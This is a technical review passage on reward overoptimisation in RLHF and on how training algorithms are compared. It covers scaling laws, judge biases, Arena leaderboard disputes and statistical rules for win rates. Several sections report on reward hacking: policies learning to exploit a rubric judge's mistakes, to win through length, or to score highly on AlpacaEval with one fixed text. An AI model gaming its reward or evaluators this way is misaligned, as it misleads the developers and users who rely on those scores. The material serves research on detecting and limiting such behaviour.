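Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. Each proxy learned from M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. The researchers sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts rather than training a policy, and used the proxy either to pick the best of N responses or to reweight the responses by the formula for the optimal policy. The highest achievable gold reward grew in line with √log M.

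√log M grows very slowly, rising by only about 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise and about 95% to 96% when they did. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

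The theory behind it treats choosing a response as choosing among independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. No policy can then improve on the average by more than σ√(2·KL). For best-of-16 this limit is 1.92σ, and the best of 16 normal draws is in fact 1.77σ above the mean on average. A second limit depends on the data:

gain ≤ σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM))

Here p is the share of responses that are relevant to a prompt. The smaller of the two limits applies. Once the KL divergence exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further from the reference model does not improve quality further and increases the risk of overoptimisation. Developers would therefore need many times more comparisons to justify even a modestly larger KL budget.

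### DPO overoptimises too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward can still be wrong about responses outside the dataset. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applied the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and related methods, replacing gold reward with win rates against human-written answers, as judged by GPT-4. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. GPT-4's judgments are only a proxy for readers' preferences, so the win rate may peak at a different point than readers' approval does.

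### What training exploits

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the reward averages out over many responses, but a policy can learn to increase the bias. The paper equates reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed reward, with growth in the average bias during training.

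Length is the best-known bias. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that longer responses accounted for much of the rise in reward during RLHF in the settings they studied. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the measured improvement over the supervised model. The longer answers may have been better, or the evaluation may also have favoured length, which is why researchers later introduced length-controlled win rates. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on length.

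A model can also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes in marking a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific prompts, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies marked the responses against the same rubrics. The researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit but all three panel members rejected.

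| | Trained with GPT-4o mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Judge's agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
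| HealthBench score, medical | Peak of 0.293 at step 200, then a decline | 0.316 at the end, still rising |

The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, but training selects for its mistakes, and by the end about two-thirds of the new medical credits were wrong by the panel's standard. The true share may be higher, because a credit counted as wrong only if the panel rejected the criterion unanimously. Results were similar for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The model trained with the weak judge also lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain by step 450, which is separate evidence that quality declined.

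The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits into three types of roughly equal size. In the first, a criterion asks for several things and the judge gives credit for a response that provides only some of them, such as an apology without a new date. In the second, the judge credits something that the response only implies. In the third, it accepts a related idea or a response on the same general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training.

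A better judge doesn't help with qualities the rubric leaves out. Even with the stronger training judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The gains were mainly in completeness and in criteria for whether something is present. Factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality declined. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to longer responses that make more claims, but their evidence is correlational.

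### How well the remedies work

In the 2019 chatbot experiments, a KL penalty prevented the endless questions that appeared without one. It did less in the simulations by Gao and colleagues. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised PPO's proxy reward but not its gold reward. It only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much like stopping sooner. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty can limit the decline in gold reward, but developers still have to find where the gold reward peaks.

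A model's score from the judge it was trained against can keep rising while its score from another judge falls. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much to run, score responses to prompts from other benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter medical model, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same responses kept rising to 72%. On science, Claude's score dropped from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. A constant bias in Claude's scoring could not explain these falls, although its errors might change as the responses do.

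As a remedy, the researchers tested leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the policy can't rely on the same criterion every time. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
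|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The science models trained without some criteria still fell 18.0 and 16.4 points from their peaks, compared with 21.5 for the one trained on the full rubric. With smaller models, leaving out criteria raised late scores by 0 to 5.3 points. Stopping at the peak would have helped more, since the full-rubric science model scored 17 points higher at its peak than its late average. That figure is slightly inflated because the same judge and prompts were used both to find the peak and to measure it.

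Early stopping requires a second judge that is accurate enough to detect the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and then compare how probable those responses are under the same policy with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more of the rubric the policy already follows without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score was highest at or near the end. However, the signal measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits.

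Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, so that a response must score well on all or most of them. Averaging cancels only the errors that the models don't share. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, an ensemble of five reduces the total by 40%, and adding more models can never reduce it by more than half. Consistent with this limit, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Running several reward models also takes more computing and memory.

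Correcting a reward for length removes one known bias, but a policy can still exploit the reward's other errors. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added a length correction to the DPO objective. It changed the win rate achievable at each KL divergence, but overoptimisation remained and may have worsened.

Fresh labels attack the cause more directly, because they show the reward model what the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gain is

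R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At the distance where a single round peaks, k rounds would give 1 + log k times the single-round gain, which is 1.7 times for two rounds and 2.4 times for four. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the researchers did not test it. The gain also can't keep growing indefinitely with more rounds, because the curve fails at very short distances. New labels also don't correct mistakes that raters keep making, such as preferring confident answers to accurate ones.

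## How is response quality measured when algorithms are compared?

Suppose a researcher trains one copy of a chatbot with PPO and another with GRPO. Researchers commonly use five measures to judge which algorithm produced the better responses. These measures differ in what they hold constant and what they can fail to detect.

| Measure | Held constant | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward after equal steps | Reward function, number of updates | How far each policy moved; errors in the reward |
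| Training reward at equal KL divergence | Reward function, distance from the reference model | Errors in the reward |
| Win rate with human raters | Prompts, opponent, instructions to raters | Faults that most raters overlook |
| Win rate with a judge | Prompts, opponent, judge | Faults that the judge overlooks or likes |
| Public voting | Voters don't know which model is which | Faults that voters can't see; differences in what people ask |

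### Reward after equal steps

The quickest way to compare algorithms is to plot each one's average reward against the number of training steps and pick the one with the higher reward at the end. However, the amount of work per step can vary. A GRPO step with 64 responses per question generates 16 times as many responses as one with four. Even when the algorithms generate the same number of responses, the reward depends on how far each policy has moved from the reference model. That distance depends partly on the learning rate and KL coefficient the researcher chooses.

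Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. By the limit given earlier, the gain in average reward at a given KL divergence is at most √(2·KL). Suppose also that algorithms A and B both achieve this maximum, so neither is more efficient, but B has a higher learning rate and moves further from the reference model in 1,000 steps.

| After 1,000 steps | A | B |
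|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2 | 8 |
| Gain in training reward | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Gain in true quality | 1.07 | 0.77 |

The last row uses the overoptimisation curve for reinforcement learning from Gao and colleagues, d(α − β log d), with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.7. B's training reward is twice A's, but its responses are worse, because quality peaked at a divergence of about 2.4 and B trained well past that point. If the researcher had stopped B at a divergence of 2, the two algorithms would have tied.

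### Reward at equal KL divergence

Plotting reward against KL divergence from the reference model, instead of against training steps, removes this advantage. The better algorithm is then the one that gets more reward at the same divergence.

The plot can also show when an algorithm diverges from the reference model more than its reward requires. In the earlier example, the reference model gives the student a curt reply with probability 0.8 and a polite one with probability 0.2. Suppose the polite reply has two equally likely versions that differ only in the greeting, and both have a reward of 1. One algorithm raises the probability of each version from 0.1 to 0.325, which gives an average reward of 0.65 at a divergence of 0.48. Another raises one version to 0.65 and eliminates the other, which gives the same average reward with less variety and a divergence of 0.93.

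Comparing algorithms at equal KL divergence isn't always fair either, as the comparison of PPO with best-of-N showed. Response length also affects the divergence, which is a sum over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token response contributes 2 and a 400-token response contributes 4, so a policy that has learned to write longer responses seems to have moved further. DPO doesn't train on a separate reward, so to compare it with PPO, a researcher has to score its responses with a reward model that only PPO trained against.

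Both plots rely on the reward being an accurate measure of response quality. To find out whether the responses improved, researchers need a measure that the algorithms did not optimise.

### Win rates and votes

In a human evaluation, two models answer the same prompts and raters choose between the answers without knowing which model wrote which. Researchers often compare every new model with one fixed opponent, and the opponent's strength affects what a gap in win rates means. If one model beats a weak opponent 90% of the time and another beats it 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the second would beat the first in 68% of direct comparisons. If their win rates were 50% and 55%, it would predict only 55%. Comparing the two models directly avoids relying on this prediction.

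Human ratings are the closest of these measures to what users want, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and raters share the blind spots described earlier. Wu and Aji found in *Style Over Substance* (2025) that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. They proposed rating each quality separately. This made language models better judges, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings.

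AlpacaEval replaces human raters with a language model. The benchmark compares a new model's responses to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023 (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo reads both responses to each instruction and outputs the probability that the new model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Arena-Hard works in a similar way, with 500 prompts in its original version.

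Researchers in 2026 still report AlpacaEval results, often alongside rubric-based benchmarks such as HealthBench. AlpacaEval's baseline model has become easy to beat, as the score of 85.4 in the MatrixReward study shows. When scores are this high, small differences in win rate can reflect large differences between models.

On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), members of the public enter their own prompts and vote for one of two anonymous models or declare a tie. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and rescales each model's estimated strength into a score, so that a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. People can ask anything, so the supply of new prompts is hard to exhaust, but different models are judged on different prompts by different voters.

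In November 2025, Arena added a ranking based on the most demanding 5.5% of its prompts. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in June 2026 it added a ranking of models that carry out tasks, based on votes and on signals such as file downloads and users' corrections.

### Removing the effect of length

Dubois and colleagues showed that AlpacaEval scores change easily with response length. They asked models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the scores with those from the standard prompt.

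| Model | Measure | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | Win rate | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The length-controlled win rate estimates what the judge would have preferred if both responses had been the same length. It comes from a logistic regression on the judge's preferences:

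P(model wins on x) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γₓ)

Here θ is the model's general strength relative to the opponent. Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so each additional paragraph has a smaller effect. The coefficient φ measures how much length helps this model. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, γₓ, which the researchers estimate once from all the models on the leaderboard. They fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, set Δ to zero and average the predictions over the 805 instructions.

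Suppose a model wins a comparison with probability 0.6, its response is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, and the length coefficient φ is 0.5. The log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and the length term is 0.5 · tanh(1) ≈ 0.38. Subtracting the length term leaves about 0.02, which gives a corrected probability of 0.51, so length accounts for nearly all of the model's lead.

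On the March 2024 leaderboard, the correction mostly helped commercial models with short responses. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote responses 44% shorter than the opponent's, and its score rose from 15.8 to 30.2. A DPO-trained Mistral model that also used best-of-16 wrote responses 28% longer than the opponent's, and its score fell from 34.9 to 30.0. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement is somewhat uncertain (p = 0.07).

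The correction can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. A simple regression attributed the shortened responses' losses to their length and raised the score from 3.7 to 25.9. Penalising large values of φ reduced the score to 12.2.

Arena adjusts for style in a similar way. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add four style differences to the Bradley–Terry regression: length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, the feature is

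z = (L_left − L_right) / (L_left + L_right)

where L is the number of tokens. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give z ≈ 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. Each feature has one coefficient for all models, unlike AlpacaEval's φ. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

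*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues extends the method to emojis and sentiment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival public ranking that also adjusts for loading time.

### When length is part of the quality

All these adjustments assume that length and formatting are separate from quality. If training teaches a chatbot to show its working on a maths question, the answer becomes both longer and better. The regression measures only how much more often longer answers win, so it can remove some of the real improvement along with the effect of padding. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised trials to separate the effects of length and formatting from those of quality.

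Lambert argues in *Beyond "Just Style"* that style is part of what users value. His example is Starling Beta, a 2024 chatbot trained with PPO. Its responses became longer in a way that helped readers, and it rose ten places on Arena.

The estimate is also unreliable for a model whose responses are nearly all long. The regression is then fitted on few short responses, so its prediction of how the model would do with less space is a guess. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests prompting such a model for shorter answers, which would add real examples to the regression.

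A useful report gives the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average response length. If both win rates rise, longer responses alone probably don't explain the gain. If only the raw win rate rises, someone has to read the responses to find out whether the extra text is useful.

### Other errors that judges make

The order of the responses can decide a close comparison. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of similar answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. AlpacaEval randomises the order so that neither model benefits systematically, but the effect of order still adds noise. If a judge picked the first response regardless of quality in 35% of comparisons, a true win rate of 70% would appear as 63%.

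People have similar biases. In May 2026, Arena reported that voters in one type of comparison favoured the response on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term to its regression for each bias.

A judge can also reward presentation over content. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), by Feuer and colleagues, found that judges' preferences did not correlate with separate tests of knowledge, safety and instruction following. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), also by Feuer and colleagues, found that when judges scored several criteria on Arena-Hard, the scores for most criteria had correlations above 0.93 with one another, so scoring them separately added little information. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), by Zheng, Pang and colleagues, showed that one fixed text, unrelated to any prompt,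 could get a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval.

Judges may also favour their own responses. Dubois and colleagues compared three judges on the same models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent throughout. Each row of the table gives one judge's win rates for four models.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
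| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

Mistral Large scored itself 13 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it, but it also scored the other three models 4 to 10 points higher. Every judge ranked the models in the same order. This suggests that judges can reliably rank models that differ widely, but two training algorithms may differ by only two or three points.

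A judge's self-preference would largely cancel out if two algorithms started from the same model and trained on the same data. It becomes a problem when only one of them learned from the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that a judge favours models trained on data from that judge or a related model. If one algorithm trains on GPT-4's labels and the other on human labels, a GPT-4 judge is a poor choice for comparing them.

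### The dispute over Arena

Public voting avoids these problems with judges, but companies can still choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models and found that a few companies had tested many unreleased models on Arena and published only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models also compete on the leaderboard.

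Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the models are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* notes that the intervals of the identical copies overlap. The 17-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 15. But the overlap doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes the higher score benefits from chance every time.

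The two sides disagree most about how much a company can gain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 models and about 50 points from testing 20, but these figures can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the models vary, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

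The size of the gain depends on the spread of the scores. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above. LMArena's 11-point gain from 50 tests therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible for voting noise alone. A gain of 100 points from 10 tests would need a standard deviation of about 65, far more than voting noise, so most of that gain would come from real differences between the models. Fresh votes remove the gain from luck but not the gain from choosing the model that Arena's voters like best. LMArena regards helping companies find their best model as a benefit, but the benefit is smaller if Arena's voters differ from the people who will use the model.

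Another disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. LMArena says that open models account for 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues' figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

Access to Arena's data can also skew comparisons between algorithms. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and doesn't represent Arena's human votes. Even so, if only one of the models has trained on similar prompts, a comparison on Arena-Hard can easily measure the training data instead of the algorithm.

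Meta's Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was a version customised for human preference, not the model it released, according to an LMArena statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Arena's rules of April 2026, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), require a company that publishes a score before release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested. Companies may still test several anonymous versions and receive the results privately. If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

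### How uncertain is a win rate?

Suppose a judge prefers the new model on 120 of 200 prompts. The win rate is 60%, and its standard error is √(0.6 · 0.4/200) ≈ 0.035. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, on either side, from 53% to 67%. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the margin would be about half as large.

This interval covers only the luck of which prompts the researcher happened to use. It treats every verdict as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from medical testing. Let θ be the win rate people would have given. Let q₁ be how often the judge picks the new model when people prefer it, and q₀ how often it picks the opponent when people prefer the opponent. The observed win rate is then

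p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the judge is right 70% of the time whichever response is better, an observed win rate of 60% is corrected to (0.6 − 0.3)/0.4 = 75%. Dividing by 0.4 also makes the interval 2.5 times as wide, so ±7 points becomes ±17. Because the new model's lead over 50% grows by the same factor, the correction doesn't change the strength of the evidence that it is better.

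This assumes that the researcher knows the judge's accuracy exactly. In practice, people have to label some comparisons to estimate it. With 100 labelled cases in which people preferred the new model and 100 in which they preferred the opponent, the margin grows to about ±25 points, and the interval runs from 50% to almost 100%.

Errors in one direction have a different effect from balanced errors, so knowing the judge's overall accuracy isn't enough. Both judges below are right 70% of the time.

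| | Balanced judge | Judge that favours the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the new model when people do | 70% | 80% |
| Picks the opponent when people do | 70% | 60% |
| Observed win rate | 60% | 60% |
| Corrected win rate | 75% | 50% |

With the second judge, the whole lead comes from judging errors. Reinforcement learning could easily cause this, because a policy that has learned to get favorable verdicts from one judge may also get undeserved ones from another.

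For the same reason, researchers can't safely measure the judge's accuracy on one model and apply it to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions with known answers. The judge Mistral Large was scored by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. On biology, it scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one of the two subjects studied, applying a shared correction to both models confidently ranked the worse one higher. Uncorrected scores can also rank models wrongly. On maths, the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's marks showed a gap of 4.6 points in the wrong direction.

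Other corrections give narrower intervals. Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's win rate on all prompts, then adds the average difference between people's verdicts and the judge's on a labelled subset. In one test in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), this method's intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the formula above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues warn that the method becomes biased if the true win rate in the labelled subset differs from that in the full test. Labelling a random sample of the test prompts avoids this bias.

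Correcting a judge with human labels may give a less precise answer than using the labels alone. If researchers use the labels only to check the judge, the formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues implies that a judge with balanced errors must be right at least 85% of the time to give a more precise answer. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena data was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval's easier comparisons.

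### Rules for a fair comparison

The reported win rate can change with how ties are treated. Suppose the new model wins on 70 of 200 prompts, loses on 50 and ties on 80. Its win rate is 55% if a tie counts as half a win, 58% if ties are dropped, and 35% if only outright wins count. The first two figures are equally strong evidence of a difference between the models, because dropping ties leaves fewer prompts and so widens the confidence interval. Readers need the number of wins, losses and ties to compare the result with another paper's.

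Testing both algorithms on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise if the analysis uses the pairing. Suppose A beats the fixed opponent on 120 of 200 prompts and B on 110. If the researcher treats these as separate samples, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of ±9.7 points. But many prompts are easy or hard for both models. Suppose both win on 95 prompts and both lose on 65. They differ on the other 40, of which A wins 25 and B wins 15. A paired analysis then reduces the margin of error to ±6.2 points. At the same rates, the confidence interval would exclude zero with just over 300 prompts, compared with about 750 without pairing.

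Training involves random sampling, so the same algorithm with a different random seed produces a different chatbot. Suppose three runs of A score 58, 61 and 64, and three runs of B score 57, 60 and 63. A leads by one point on average, with a 95% margin of about ±7 points. Testing a single run of each on 10,000 prompts would compare those two chatbots precisely, but it wouldn't show which algorithm is better. Even two runs per algorithm give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs.

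Trying many variants creates the same problem as private testing on Arena. If a researcher tests ten variants that are no better than the baseline, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one seems significantly different is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%, assuming the tests are independent. With 200 prompts and a standard error of 3.5 points, the best of the ten will appear about 5 points better than it is. To correct for this, researchers can require a p-value below 0.05/10 = 0.005 or test the winner again on new prompts. Picking the best checkpoint of a run creates the same problem.

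Testing on new prompts doesn't correct for unequal tuning, because tuning really does improve scores. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points across plausible settings of the learning rate and the KL coefficient. The best of 20 settings will be about 3.7 points above the average setting. If a researcher tries 20 settings for a new algorithm and takes the baseline's single setting from an earlier paper, the new algorithm can win by nearly 4 points without being better. Both algorithms need the same number of trials, or the same total computing if one uses more per run. They also need the same starting model, training prompts, reward and maximum response length, since a difference in any of these could produce the gap attributed to the algorithm.

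## Which algorithms score best, and how stable is the ranking?

Published comparisons of training algorithms rarely meet all of these conditions, and the top-scoring algorithm differs between them. Some of this disagreement comes from what the researchers chose to compare, and the rest from the starting model, its size, the task or chance.

### The dispute of 2024

At the start of 2024, PPO was the established algorithm for RLHF, but many developers of open models had switched to DPO because it needed less compute. *Back to Basics* argued that PPO was needlessly complex and found that REINFORCE and its variant RLOO did better. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared PPO and DPO on dialogue and code in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* and found that PPO did better once they had tuned it carefully. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found PPO better in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*,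 but only slightly. They varied the preference data, reward model and training prompts as well as the algorithm, and better preference data made the biggest difference. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* and found that online training had higher win rates.

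These findings are compatible, because REINFORCE, RLOO and PPO are all online, while the DPO they were compared with was mostly offline. PPO may therefore have beaten DPO because it trained on fresh responses, not because of its clipping or value model. Meta tested this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) by running DPO on a fixed set of responses, on responses refreshed at intervals, and on responses from the current policy. Fully online DPO and DPO with regular refreshes did about as well as GRPO on both maths and open-ended instructions, while DPO on the fixed responses did much worse.

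### Google's 3,500 training runs

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) followed up *Back to Basics* with many more algorithms and settings. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The policy was Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned for each task. For each algorithm, the researchers tried three learning rates, three strengths of KL penalty and three values of a setting specific to that algorithm, making over 3,500 training runs in total. They picked the best runs using the reward and the overlap with human-written text (ROUGE), then measured how often each resulting model beat its starting model on 200 prompts.

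The table shows these win rates, in per cent, for seven of the 18 algorithms in the results. A 2-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model each scored the responses. IPO is a variant of DPO that trains towards a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one.

| Algorithm | Summaries, 2B scorer | Summaries, 7B scorer | Helpful and harmless, 2B scorer | Helpful and harmless, 7B scorer |
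|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62 | 69 | 67 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66 | 69 | 64 | 69 |
| GRPO | 65 | 75 | 63 | 68 |
| REINFORCE | 60 | 64 | 62 | 67 |
| PPO | 54 | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| Rejection sampling | 64 | 68 | 52 | 58 |
| IPO | 66 | 69 | 48 | 51 |

With 200 prompts, a win rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 6.6 points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 9 points if the results aren't paired by prompt. DPO's four-point lead over GRPO on the helpful-and-harmless prompts is well within this margin, and GRPO leads on summaries. Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO that collected new preferences during training, so DPO's good result is consistent with the finding that online training works better.

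PPO's lower position is better supported. It trails DPO, GRPO and both forms of REINFORCE by 5 to 17 points in all four columns. Its 10-point gap to DPO on the helpful-and-harmless prompts is just large enough to be significant on its own. However, the four columns cover only two PPO models, one for each task. The only PPO-specific setting in the sweep was the sampling temperature, so the researchers did not vary the clipping range or any value-model settings. They attribute PPO's results to its tight limits on each update, but did not test looser limits.

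Most algorithms also did best at the lowest learning rate in the sweep, so an even lower rate might have improved their scores and changed the ranking.

IPO is a top performer only on summaries, although the abstract lists it with DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N as "consistently top-performing". On the helpful-and-harmless prompts, IPO won 48% and 51% of comparisons, no better than the model it started from, and ranked 13th of 18. Rejection sampling, which the abstract calls best-of-N, also fell from near the top on summaries to the middle on these prompts. Across all 18 algorithms, the rank correlation between the two tasks is about 0.7 with the 7B scorer, so an algorithm's rank on one task only roughly predicts its rank on the other.

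The 2B scorer is almost certainly the reward model that the algorithms trained against, since the paper describes only one 2B reward model, but the paper doesn't state this. If so, the 2B win rates show how well each algorithm raised the reward it trained on, and IPO's 48% means that it failed to do so, which suggests unsuitable settings more than a bad objective. The 7B scorer gave all 18 algorithms higher win rates than the 2B scorer did on the helpful-and-harmless prompts, by 2 to 6 points, although one would expect training against the 2B scorer to inflate its win rates. The 7B scorer also ranked the algorithms in the same order, apart from ties. There is therefore no sign that any algorithm did well by exploiting flaws peculiar to the 2B model, but the two scorers may share flaws because both are Gemma models.

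Spangher and colleagues estimate that the 7B judge is right 70% of the time. If its errors were equally common in both directions, even a model that people always preferred would win only 70% of comparisons on average. So GRPO's 75% win rate on summaries must be at least partly due to chance or to errors that favour trained models.

Some runs also broke down. One model's summary of a post about a relationship was "increa" repeated more than a hundred times. The researchers warn that such collapses sometimes earned artificially high rewards, which is a risk when the reward helps decide which run represents an algorithm.

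### Changing the starting model

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) proposed a way to learn a reward from example responses and used DPO and GRPO as baselines. They worked with two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 example responses to prompts from Anthropic's data, half for adults and half for children. For DPO, the example was the preferred response, and a response saved earlier from Qwen was the rejected one. For GRPO, a larger Gemma model scored each response for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reward was the average of the two scores.

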